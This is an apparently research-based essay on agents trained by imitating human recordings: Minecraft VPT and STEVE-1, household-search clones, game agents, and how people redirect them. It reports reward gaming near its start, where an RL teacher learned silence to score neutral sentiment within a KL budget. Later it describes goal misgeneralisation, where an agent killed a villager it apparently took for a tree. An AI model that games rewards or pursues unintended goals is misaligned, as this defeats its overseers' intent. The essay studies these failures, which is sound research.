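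The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The imitator is idealised, and no computer could run it. Something must happen that is both new and simple to describe, and the agent must be capable enough to find a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The result is dangerous only if such a policy is also bad for people, which requires a reward that doesn't capture what they want. The theorem doesn't directly describe a network like VPT, because VPT doesn't make predictions by weighing all possible programs.

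The researchers therefore ran a practical experiment with Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The original Mixtral played the student and also served as the policy the agent had to stay close to. For each conversation, the agent had a fixed total budget of 10 or 20 nats for diverging from that policy. Companies use the same kind of penalty on divergence when they train language models on human preferences.

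With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the reward program scored its empty replies as neutral, or 0.5 out of 1. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently.

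A budget of 10 nats can let the agent always do something that Mixtral would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent had moved further from human behavior than from Mixtral's imitation of it. GPT-3.5, another language model, compared pairs of conversations and preferred the original Mixtral's to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89%.

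Making conversations longer while keeping the total budget the same lowered the average penalty per word. Yet the 20-nat agent sent empty messages more often, and the 10-nat agent sent them about as often as before. This supports the earlier arithmetic about small changes adding up.

The experiment confirms that an agent can use a small budget to switch to simple behaviour that people would rarely choose, but not that nearly optimal behaviour is generally simple, which the theorem also requires. The results come from only six agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned poorly.

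Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. When the models differ, these probabilities can add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one of the models is correct, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator efficiently, and it could ask for help often in an open world where new things keep happening.

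### Skills are not chosen goals

Most of these studies measure skills. Engineers decided that VPT should make a diamond pickaxe and that the NetHack agent should score points. The results show whether an agent can still smelt iron after training, but not whether it would choose to without a reward. To study chosen goals, researchers would have to let an agent pick its own goals before and after reinforcement learning, and compare how often it picks each one with how often people do. No one appears to have done this.

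The formula for π* does give a prediction for one kind of self-directed agent. Suppose the robot at the desk is rewarded for learning progress and penalized when its choice of goals departs from the person's. While it is still learning to handle the block, it earns 0.3 for choosing the block and nothing for choosing anything else. With β at 0.1, it should choose the block 92% of the time. Once it has mastered the block, the drawer and the buttons, it earns nothing for any of them, and its best choice is to return to the person's 40%, 35% and 25%.

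The human prior would then have more influence after the robot had nothing left to learn than while it was learning. A penalty that faded over time, like VPT's, could change this. If the penalty faded faster than the robot's learning progress, even a little remaining progress on the block could keep the robot away from the drawer.

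## Which human habits come with the data?

A self-directed agent that falls back on its human prior inherits a preference for drawers over buttons, and it may also copy how people move and how they treat others. It will lack behaviors that people never performed on camera. Researchers have to look for each of these effects in a different way, and they also have to rule out mistakes that the agent did not learn from people.

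### Choice of activity

People at a desk press the buttons in front of them, and people who upload videos tend to film what they think viewers will like. An agent that learns from either group could have the same bias in its goal distribution. VPT comes closest to measuring such a bias, but its result is ambiguous.

Baker and colleagues found that as VPT kept training on web video, its loss on the contractors' play eventually rose. A difference between the activities uploaders and contractors choose would explain this, because the policy was imitating uploaders more and more closely.

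The loss on a frame is −log p, where p is the probability the policy gave to the action the person took. Suppose contractors often stop to tidy their inventory, which uploaders skip because it is dull to watch. If the policy's probability of opening the inventory falls from 5% to 1%, its loss on a frame where a contractor opens it rises from 3.0 to 4.6. But the loss would rise just as much if the contractors' screens looked unfamiliar and the policy had become confident about the wrong action.

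Baker and colleagues lean towards the unfamiliar screens as the explanation, because a little training on house-building quickly improved the policy's predictions. They say the evidence isn't conclusive. House-building is a narrow activity, so it should teach little about what contractors do when they are free to choose, but it shows what their game looks like. It could also teach habits contractors have in both settings, such as how they move items around.

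The labels may also have contributed to the rise in contractor loss. The policy learned from actions that the inverse dynamics model had inferred, but the contractor loss compares the policy's predictions with the keys people pressed, so a policy that had learned the model's mistakes would do worse. The rise had little visible effect on behaviour, since the policy did not collect noticeably fewer items as the loss increased.

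Comparing the players directly would be more useful than plotting another loss curve. Researchers could ask uploaders to play in the contractors' software, once for an audience and once in private, and count what they do each time.

People given the same goal make different choices. In *Habitat-Web*, Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues (2022) collected 20 searches for a cabinet, all starting from the same spot in a virtual house. People often went to different cabinets, and those who chose the same one took different routes.

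### Ways of acting

The cabinet searches were part of a much larger study of how people look for things. Online workers steered a virtual robot through 3D scans of real homes to find an object such as a chair. The robot had a camera but no map, and it moved forward 25 cm or turned 30 degrees at a time. The researchers trained an agent to imitate 70,000 of these searches and compared it with Red Rabbit, an agent trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for exploring and for approaching the object.

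In unfamiliar homes, the clone found the object in 35.4% of tests and Red Rabbit in 34.6%, compared with 93.7% for people. The two agents were about equally successful, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain differences in how they searched. Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained an agent to imitate shortest paths, which a program computed using a full map of each home.

They report that the human clone peeked into rooms, checked corners for small objects and turned on the spot to look around. To measure such behaviour, they sampled 300 tests for each method and defined several patterns:

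- A peek means returning to the previous room after only about ten steps in a new one.
- A panoramic turn means standing in one place and turning left and right.
- A beeline means taking ten forward steps in a row within the last 15 steps before reaching the object.
- An exhaustive search means seeing at least 75% of the area a robot could reach.

They did not count corner checks, so the evidence for those is only descriptive.

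| Behaviour | People | Cloned from people | Cloned from shortest paths | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peeks | 13.8% | 19.6% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| Panoramic turns | 5.1% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Beelines | 23.6% | 10.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Exhaustive search | 52.1% | 55.3% | 10.1% | 49.0% |

Panoramic turns are the clearest sign of copying. People and the agent cloned from them made these turns about equally often, and the other two agents never did. One of those two was also a clone, so cloning alone does not produce the turns.

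Peeking is harder to interpret. Red Rabbit, which had no human demonstrations, peeked in almost 10% of tests, which suggests that some peeking is simply a good way to search a house. The human clone peeked more than people did, though the margins of error are wide. Any quick return to a room also counts as peeking, even if the agent wandered back through the door because it was lost.

The clone made beelines less than half as often as people, but it also reached the object much less often. Dividing by overall success rates gives about 29 beelines per 100 successful searches for the clone and 25 for people. Red Rabbit succeeded about as often as the clone but almost never made a beeline.

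The clone also copied people's habit of standing around. The researchers suspect that people in a related task, which involved picking up objects and putting them somewhere, used idle moments to plan. A clone can reproduce the pause without planning, and the reward for finding a chair would not teach it to pause.

Useful human habits might give an agent a better start for reinforcement learning. *PIRLNav* (Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving cloned agents further training in which they earned reward only for finding the object. One agent had learned from people, one from shortest paths, and one from a program that explores as much of the home as possible until it spots the object, then takes the shortest route to it.

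The human clone started out the most successful, which could have explained any later advantage. The researchers therefore also compared versions of the three clones that succeeded equally often in the training homes, about 48% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the agent that started from human searches succeeded in 66.1% of tests in unfamiliar homes, compared with 51.3% for the agent that started from the exploration program and 43.6% for the one that started from shortest paths.

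The researchers think people do better because they adapt their search to the object. Someone looking for a microwave will probably try the kitchen before the bathroom, whereas the exploration program covers the house the same way whatever the target.

The team used no KL penalty, so nothing explicitly pulled the agent back towards the human clone. Reinforcement learning here uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect, and a new critic's poor estimates can damage a good policy. To protect the clone's skills, the team kept the policy fixed until the critic had learned from the clone's own attempts, then gradually increased the policy's learning rate. In a test with 20,000 demonstrations, reinforcement learning raised success from 52.0% to 61.9% with these precautions, but only to 53.6% without them.

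These are all success rates, so they don't measure whether the agent still peeked into rooms or turned on the spot. It may have kept those habits, or used them to get started and then replaced them with something better. Measuring the habits before and after reinforcement learning, using the *Habitat-Web* definitions, would help distinguish these possibilities.

People also react late, and a clone can learn the delay. Suppose a game runs at 60 frames a second and an enemy fires at frame 200. A player who needs 100 milliseconds to react presses the dodge key at frame 206. Behavioural cloning pairs the key press with the picture at frame 206, so the agent learns to dodge only once the shot is closer.

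Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, corrected for this by pairing the picture at frame i with the action at frame i + d. A shift of five frames, or 83 milliseconds, gave the largest improvement in three of the five Atari games they had recordings of. It made little difference in Ms. Pac-Man. Video Pinball did best with no shift, though its clones scored below a random agent.

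In a second set of Atari recordings, the game waited for the player to act, so there was less delay to correct, and a shift of 33 milliseconds brought smaller improvements. In the shooter Doom, a shift of 114 milliseconds helped slightly. Kanervisto and colleagues recommend moving recorded human actions about 100 milliseconds earlier.

An inverse dynamics model like VPT's would probably preserve the player's reaction delay, because it infers when the player pressed a key and not what the player had seen beforehand. Players can also press a key early because they expect something to happen, and shifting every action by the same amount to correct for the delay makes those examples worse.

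Individual players have habits too. In a study of a Doom task where the player has to collect medical kits to stay alive, all three players got the highest possible score in every recorded game. Yet agents cloned from them averaged from 4 to 11 points, depending on the player, while an agent acting at random scored about 3. The researchers attribute the spread to differences in how the three people played. Perhaps one followed a regular route that a network could copy easily, while another kept improvising.

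### Conduct

Games often reward behaviour that would be wrong elsewhere. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) examined 25 text adventures from Infocom, a 1980s games company. Players read a description of a scene and type what they want to do. A team of students spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelling actions that were morally good or bad. They rated each for severity from 1 to 3, with murder at 3, theft at 2 and attempted theft at 1.

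The researchers then followed step-by-step walkthroughs written by expert players and found that 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. One game gives the player points for gruesomely killing a lizard, while another gives none for helping an old man.

The 17.2% figure mostly reflects what the games' designers decided to reward, not how often players choose to do wrong. It leaves out every action that earned no points, and the experts wrote the walkthroughs to reach the maximum score quickly, with few unnecessary immoral acts. If a game awards ten points for stealing a lamp, every walkthrough that reaches the maximum score must include the theft, whether or not its writer enjoyed it.

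The label also covers any act that is bad in some respect, even if something else justifies it. To learn what players want, researchers would have to count how often players steal when stealing earns them nothing, or when an honest route earns just as much.

The distinction matters less for a clone. A clone trained on those walkthroughs would learn to take the lamp without learning that the person took it for points. It might then take lamps in a game that gives no points for them.

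Baker and colleagues, who developed VPT, did not expect their own models to cause direct harm, but they warned that extending the method to other domains could bring problems seen in other systems trained on internet data, such as "emulating inappropriate behavior". They report no measurements of such behavior, but they mention that the policy raided villages more often after training on recordings of contractors whose task was to build a house.

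Taking things from a village chest is an ordinary part of Minecraft and harms nobody. A household robot that emptied other people's cupboards would harm their owners, but nobody has shown that a habit learned in a game carries over in this way.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often agents trained on gameplay attack bystanders or steal when they have nothing to gain. Such a study would have to account for what each game requires, because recent datasets contain a lot of footage from shooters, where players are supposed to shoot opponents. An agent that shot its own teammates more often than human players do would be more worrying.

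### What people leave out

An agent can't copy what never appears in its recordings, and rare events have very little influence on training. Suppose players fall into a certain kind of trap once every 1,000 hours and take two seconds to escape. VPT's 70,000 hours would contain 70 escapes, or 2,800 frames out of about five billion. A policy could get all of those frames wrong with almost no effect on its average loss.

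Researchers create some gaps when they decide which recordings to keep. *Habitat-Web* accepted a search only if the person ended up within a metre of the object, and set no time limit. This encouraged people to explore thoroughly. But no accepted recording shows someone deciding that the house has no such object and giving up, so an agent cloned from these searches has no example of when to abandon one.

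*PIRLNav* ran into a related problem. The human demonstrations contained only successes, so a critic trained on them would have become far too optimistic. The critic had to learn from the clone's own attempts, which included failures.

Some habits appear in human data but can be too rare for an agent to learn well. The team examined 592 failures of their best agent by hand. In 21% of them, the object it was looking for was on another floor and the agent failed to use the stairs. The researchers think this is because climbing stairs is difficult to learn and few searches require it. Reinforcement learning had not solved the problem, and they suggest having the agent practise such searches more often.

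Safe responses are especially easy to lose from the data because they often consist of doing very little. Someone who is unsure what to do may wait, back away or ask for help. The filters that removed inactivity from VPT's and NitroGen's training data probably also removed some moments when waiting was the right choice. Robot play data has similar gaps. An operator would stop the arm if a child reached across the desk, but the data doesn't show this because no children are present at recording sessions.

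Omissions can be useful when the missing behaviour is harmful. If nobody in the videos burns down a village, a clone will seldom try to. But the clone must still act in situations its recordings never covered, and it may respond as if it were in a familiar situation that looks similar.

### Habit or mistake?

Jucys and colleagues think the VPT agent that punched a villager to death under some leaves mistook him for a tree, so the attack may not reflect bad conduct learned from human players. They designed the scene to test for this mistake, because image-recognition networks often identify objects by incidental features. In ordinary villages, the agent sometimes attacked villagers standing under leaves, but stopped after they ran away. The researchers therefore put a villager where the trunk of an oak tree had been and fenced him in with four invisible blocks, and the agent killed him with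 about 20 punches.

Several observations support the idea of mistaken identity. In one episode, the agent attacked the villager and then opened its inventory, as it normally does after chopping a tree, but the inventory was empty. The researchers also mapped which parts of the picture most influenced the agent's actions. From a distance, a tree's leaves seemed to matter more than its trunk, which might explain why a villager under leaves was at risk. The activity in one of the network's image-processing layers showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree.

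The agent may still have registered some difference between the villager and a real tree, since the tree had slightly more influence when both were in view. The researchers acknowledge that such influence maps have known weaknesses, so the empty inventory is perhaps more persuasive evidence, although it comes from a single episode.

Jucys and colleagues also studied the network's attention, which determines how much it uses each frame from the last 6.4 seconds. They recorded 15 seconds in which the agent ran to the villager, punched him for about three seconds, and looked up to chop the logs above him. They then replayed the frames and switched off each of the 8,192 attention outputs in turn.

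Switching off a single output meaningfully changed the probability of an attack only when the agent was undecided, not when that probability was already close to 0% or 100%. This shows that the decision to attack did not depend on any one of these outputs, but it is weak evidence about what the agent took the villager for.

The researchers call this case goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. The agent walked up to the villager, aimed and kept hitting him, so its skills still worked but it used them on the wrong target. An agent that had lost its skills would have bumped into things or punched the air.

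STEVE-1 did something similar when Jucys and colleagues told it to chop trees near a village. It ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. This is less clearly a mistake, because village houses in Minecraft often contain real logs.

To show that a behaviour is inherited, researchers would have to change the recordings and see whether the behaviour changes. They could train one clone on footage with every attack on a villager removed, and another on footage with the same amount of unrelated material removed. If only the second clone attacked the villager under the tree, the behaviour would probably have come from players who attacked villagers. If both did, the clones would more likely be misapplying the human habit of chopping trees. Testing each clone before and after reinforcement learning would show whether reward for wood made the attacks more common.

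The scene also needs controls. Testing the agent with a villager held still in the open would show how much the leaves matter. Human players should face the villager under the tree too, since the agent can hardly have copied its response from people if people don't respond that way.

Training several copies of the agent would also help. Jucys and colleagues studied only one, and compared themselves to a biology lab "with a single rat". Networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights can behave alike in familiar situations and differently in strange ones, so a common human habit should appear in nearly every copy, while a mistake about an odd scene may appear in only some. Agreement between copies is weaker evidence than the results of changing the recordings, because every copy could learn the same misleading link between leaves and wood.

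Panoramic turns would be easier to start with than villagers. Only about one in 20 human searches included such a turn, so researchers could leave those searches out, retrain the agent and see whether it still stops to look around.

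## How can people redirect an agent trained on human behaviour?

Researchers can rid an agent of a habit, such as stopping to look around, by editing the recordings it learns from, but they then have to train it again from the start. Redirecting an existing agent usually takes less work. One way is to train it further to imitate chosen footage, as when VPT learned to make tools from recordings of people building houses. A person can also give the agent an instruction whenever it runs, train it to prefer one habit over another, or show it something worth practising.

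### Telling the agent what to do

The original VPT has no input for instructions. Baker and colleagues tried adding one by training a version of VPT on captions of what people said in the videos, and called the result weakly steerable. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) report in *STEVE-1* that this version tended to follow its default behaviour instead of its instructions. Narration is probably a poor source of instructions because a player may talk about sheep while chopping wood.

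STEVE-1, a Minecraft agent built on VPT, gets its training goals from what happens later in a recording. A program picks random moments in the recording. For each one, MineCLIP turns the last 16 frames into a list of numbers, which becomes the goal for every frame since the previous chosen moment. Suppose the program picks frame 100, where the player is digging up dirt, and frame 300, where the player is swimming. Frames 1 to 100 then have digging as their goal, and frames 101 to 300 have swimming. VPT's behavioural cloning then continues with these goals as an extra input. Play-GCBC does something similar with robot play, but STEVE-1's goal is a short clip instead of a single state, and it changes partway through the recording, so the policy is trained on switching from one goal to another.

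To let people give instructions in text, a second network converts MineCLIP's code for a sentence into a code for the kind of clip the sentence describes. It learned from 2,000 clips that people labelled by hand, totalling less than half an hour, and from more pairs of text and clips that a program matched. The computing cost only $60, not counting the far larger cost of training VPT and MineCLIP.

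Some of STEVE-1's training goals came from machines, because VPT agents generated 15 million of its 54 million frames of gameplay. To make this play more varied, the researchers switched between agents at random, reset their memories and turned them to face new directions.

### When the default behaviour wins

Even after this training, STEVE-1 often ignored its goal. Lifshitz and colleagues dealt with this by borrowing a technique from image generators called classifier-free guidance. During training, they hid the goal 10% of the time, so the same network also learned what to do without one. When the agent runs, the network scores every action twice, once with the goal and once without it, and combines the scores as

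(1 + λ) f(o, z) − λ f(o),

where o stands for the frames so far, f(o, z) is the score with the goal, f(o) is the score without it, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, so the new probability of an action is proportional to

p(a | o, z) × [p(a | o, z) / p(a | o)]^λ.

Raising λ favours actions that the instruction makes more likely, even if they are still unlikely. Suppose the policy would dig with probability 1% without an instruction, and "get dirt" raises this to 3%. The agent then digs 3% of the time with λ at 0, 47% with λ at 3, and 96% with λ at 6.

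With the guidance scale λ at its best settings, between about 5 and 7, STEVE-1 collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as it did without guidance (λ = 0). The network was the same in both cases, so it must already have been able to respond to these goals, but without guidance it usually followed its default behaviour instead.

Stronger guidance than this made the agent worse, possibly because guidance also magnifies errors about rare actions. If the network wrongly predicts that a goal raises the probability of a useless action from 0.001% to 0.01%, a λ of 6 multiplies that action's weight by a million.

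The Minecraft agent Mirror uses the same formula in its video planner. Mirror's weight w equals 1 + λ, so its usual setting of w = 7 corresponds to λ = 6, which is within the range that worked best for STEVE-1.

The table compares STEVE-1, when told to do each thing, with two versions of VPT.

| Measure | Compared with VPT without instructions | Compared with VPT trained on captions |
|---|---|---|
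| Dirt collected | 75 times as much | 3.3 times as much |
| Seeds collected | 22 times as many | 8.1 times as many |
| Wood collected | 4.9 times as much | 4.4 times as much |
| Distance travelled | 4.3 times as far | 2.2 times as far |

Captions appear to have had some effect. The captioned VPT collected about 23 times as much dirt as the version without instructions (the first column divided by the second), but only 1.1 times as much wood, which VPT tends to collect anyway. This comparison is rough because the captioned agent's results come from OpenAI's own tests, which lasted twice as long.

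STEVE-1 also learned some responses sooner than others. Its travel distance improved little after 20 million frames of training, probably because running around is close to what VPT does by default. Its collection of wood and dirt began to improve rapidly only after 60 million frames.

The default behaviour that competes with an instruction may not be purely human. When the researchers compared four starting networks, the best was a version of VPT that had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so some of its habits could have come from OpenAI's rewards.

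### What an instruction can't supply

STEVE-1 could do each step of building a tower or making planks, but a person had to put the steps in order. It almost never succeeded when researchers asked only for the tower or the planks. When they had it gather dirt first and then asked for the tower, it succeeded 50% of the time. Having it gather logs before making planks raised success to 70%.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. The agent collected an average of 9.2 blocks when prompted with "get dirt" and 26.7 with a longer prompt that asked for dirt in several different ways. A user has no obvious way to know in advance that the longer prompt will work better.

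A person can avoid the problem of wording an instruction by using video. STEVE-1 accepts a 16-frame clip in place of a sentence, and GROOT, another Minecraft agent, takes a reference video as its goal. A video can show how to do something as well as what to achieve, but the agent may copy details that the user doesn't care about. When researchers showed STEVE-1 a clip of a tower, it eventually learned to gather logs and build a small tower, probably because the tower in the clip was made of logs.

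### Training the agent to prefer one route

An instruction affects an agent only while someone is giving it. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) instead changed what an agent does by default. They used Bleeding Edge, a commercial team game for the Xbox. Players start at one of four points on a small island and run to one of three jumppads, which launch them towards different parts of the main island. A good player reaches a jumppad in about ten seconds. Human players use all three jumppads, but the researchers wanted an agent that always used the one they chose.

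They trained the agent in four stages:

1. It cloned 9,875 hours of ordinary matches. In 1,000 test runs, it reached a jumppad 56% of the time, with a bias towards the middle one that reflected human play.
2. It cloned 300 successful runs, 100 to each jumppad. It then reached a jumppad 89% of the time and used the three more evenly, with over 30% of runs ending at the left one.
3. A program compared pairs of the agent's own runs. A run to the chosen jumppad beat a run to another one, which beat a run that reached none. Within each group, shorter runs won. A reward model learned to predict these preferences, in the same way as SENSEI's network learned GPT-4's preferences between images.
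4. The agent practised for 9,600 runs, or about a day of play, with the reward model's score as its reward.

After this training, the agent went to the left jumppad in nearly every run, but after a day of practice it reached the right one only about 40% of the time.

This happened because the agent rarely reached the right jumppad from the right-hand side of the island. Two of the starting points are on that side, but only 1% of the agent's successful runs to the right jumppad began there. If 30% of all runs ended at the right jumppad, an agent starting on the right would have reached it about once in 170 attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore had very few successes to build on, much as VPT had almost no chance to learn to smelt iron.

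Jelley and colleagues solved this by adding another round of cloning before the reinforcement learning. For this round, they used the 20% of runs that the reward model scored highest. The agent then learned to reach the right jumppad nearly every time, within the same amount of practice.

The second stage seems to have caused the imbalance. It made the agent more successful but its routes less varied. When the researchers skipped it, they could train the agent towards either side about equally well, but the agent learned more slowly and ended up less reliable. Removing unwanted variety early can therefore make an agent harder to redirect later.

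### How much human judgement does this take?

The researchers trained reward models on between 100 and 500,000 comparisons. Every pair of runs counts as a comparison, so 500,000 comparisons require only about 1,000 runs (1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500), and 100 require about 15 (15 × 14 / 2 = 105).

About 100 comparisons were enough for a reward model to correctly predict over 90% of preferences between new runs. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could label 100 comparisons in under an hour. Every reward model they tried could consistently send the agent left, although those trained on more comparisons generally worked better.

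However, a program made the comparisons instead of people. It based them on which jumppad each run had reached, so they were always correct and consistent. The method would be most useful for preferences that are hard to program, such as a style of play, and people are likely to be less consistent when judging those.

A reward model can also learn the wrong preference even when every label is correct. Most of the reward models used the agent's own network to interpret the video, but the researchers trained some without it. As these models received more comparisons, their accuracy for the right-hand jumppad fell to about 20%, which is worse than guessing. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to prefer short runs from one starting point, where 84% of successful runs to the right began.

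The team found they did not need a KL penalty to keep the agent near its earlier behaviour, probably because they trained only the last part of the network. But the tests ended when the agent reached a jumppad or ran out of time, so they don't show whether learning to go left also changed how it fought or moved after it landed.

### Showing a self-directed robot something new

Unlike STEVE-1 and the Bleeding Edge agent, some robots choose what to practise, and people can redirect them with occasional demonstrations. *Bootstrapping Intrinsically Motivated Learning with Human Demonstration* (Nguyen, Baranes and Oudeyer, 2011) showed this with a simulated arm holding a fishing rod. The robot had to learn to land the hook at any point on the water. Each cast was a list of 24 numbers that controlled six joints, and most random casts landed near the same spot.

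On its own, the robot chooses its targets by learning progress. It divides the water into regions and gives each attempt a competence score, which is 0 for a perfect cast and −1 for a very bad one. The interest of a region is

|Σ_older γ − Σ_newer γ| / ζ,

where γ is the competence score, ζ is the number of recent attempts it considers, and the two sums cover the older and newer halves of those attempts. The robot mostly picks targets in regions of high interest. The formula ignores whether competence is rising or falling, so the robot also returns to places where it has become worse.

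The method with demonstrations is called SGIM-D, for "Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation by Demonstration". After every 150 movements, a teacher interrupts to show the robot a cast and where the hook lands. The robot stores the example as if it had made the cast itself, repeats the movement a few times with small variations, and goes back to choosing its own targets, which can now include the place where the teacher's hook landed. A demonstration therefore changes which goals the robot tries and how it pursues them, but not how it measures success.

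Suppose a robot at the desk uses this method and has always failed to balance the block on the edge of the drawer. Its competence isn't changing, so its interest in balancing is zero. Someone then shows it how. Its imitations start to succeed, and its interest in balancing rises to 0.14, while its interest in the drawer and the block stays at 0.02 each. If it chooses in proportion to interest, it will spend 78% of its attempts on balancing. Once it can balance the block reliably, its interest falls back towards zero. If the robot had been unable to imitate the demonstration, its interest might never have risen.

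In the fishing experiment, the robot made 5,000 movements and saw about 33 demonstrations. On average, it landed the hook closer to the test targets than a robot that explored alone or one that only imitated the latest demonstration. Nguyen and colleagues consider the difference in coverage more important than the difference in accuracy. The robot with a teacher thoroughly explored a part of the water that the robot exploring alone ignored. Very few casts land there, so a robot is unlikely to make one by chance, and until it does, it has no progress in that area to guide its exploration.

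The teacher in this experiment was a program. The researchers took its 27 demonstrations from earlier runs of random and autonomous exploration, choosing the most repeatable casts. The result therefore shows the value of a good example but provides no evidence about human habits.

In *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills*, Nguyen and Oudeyer (2018) recorded 127 casts by an expert teacher, who moved a real robot arm by hand while the simulated arm copied it. The robot saw a demonstration every 30 movements, five times as often as in the earlier study. The researchers report that it learned to produce varied outcomes and gained more precise control over large areas. But the teacher was aiming at a grid of points they had set, so the demonstrations reflect the grid more than what a person would do with a fishing rod for fun.

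### Guiding play without taking it over

SGIM-D is an early example of the teachable autotelic agents that Sigaud and colleagues later called for. They compare teaching such an agent to guided play, in which an adult joins a child's play to make it more fruitful without dictating each step.

Studies of children suggest that playing freely with a toy first lets them develop their own interests, which an adult can then direct. Agents trained on human recordings instead see what people do before they explore anything. The fishing experiments don't show whether this order matters for a machine, because their demonstrations came at regular intervals throughout.

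Good tutors also adjust to what a learner can already do. SGIM-D's teacher did this only crudely, by choosing at random among outcomes the robot hadn't reached. *Help Me Explore* (2022) describes a program that adjusts more closely to its learner, GANGSTR, an agent that arranges five blocks. The program has a map of every possible arrangement, in which two arrangements are neighbours if moving one block turns one into the other. It tracks which arrangements the agent has discovered and suggests goals at the edge of that set or just beyond it. If the agent has stacked three blocks but never four, for example, the program might suggest the stack of three and then the stack of four.

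In other episodes, GANGSTR chooses its own goal. It can pick one it discovered alone or practise one the partner proposed, starting with those it previously failed to reach. The partner's suggestions can therefore affect what the agent practises even when the partner is silent. A person would find it hard to play the partner's role in a kitchen, where nobody has a map of every possible arrangement.

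### Does the change last?

These methods differ in what they ask of people and in what should happen when people stop helping.

| Method | What people provide | What it changes | Likely effect of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with guidance | A sentence or clip for each goal | The agent's current actions | Default behaviour returns |
| Preference training | Comparisons between runs | The agent's default behaviour | The change stays until further training alters it |
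| Demonstrations | An example every so often | Goals and movements | Skill remains, but interest fades |
| Suggested goals | A goal in some episodes | Goals | The agent may rehearse old suggestions |

The last column is mostly inference from how the methods work. STEVE-1 and the Bleeding Edge agent never choose their own goals, so their results can't show whether people could still redirect an agent that does. SGIM-D's robot does choose its own goals, but a teacher interrupted it every 30 or 150 movements, so there were only short periods in which to see what it would do alone. SIMA 2's self-improvement loop doesn't test this either, because another model keeps setting the tasks.

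Preference training could be fragile in a self-directed agent, though it may look like the most durable method. If the agent that always goes left began learning from curiosity, nothing in the new reward would favour the left jumppad. It might drift back to using all three jumppads, or lose the route altogether, as VPT lost the ability to make a wooden pickaxe. Keeping the learned preference as part of the reward could prevent this without further human effort, but the agent would then have much longer to find behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

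To test directly how long redirection lasts, researchers could first let a robot at the desk choose its own goals and record how often it picks each one. They would then use one of these methods to direct it towards the block, stop all human input, and let it keep learning for much longer than the redirection took. A second robot would get the same amount of practice without being redirected. Researchers would then compare how often the two robots picked each goal over time.

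The researchers would also have to decide what counts as a lasting lesson. A robot that has learned to balance the block on the drawer has little reason to keep doing it, so it may try less often even if the lesson has not worn off. They could add a second drawer of a different height and see which robot is first to try balancing the block on it.
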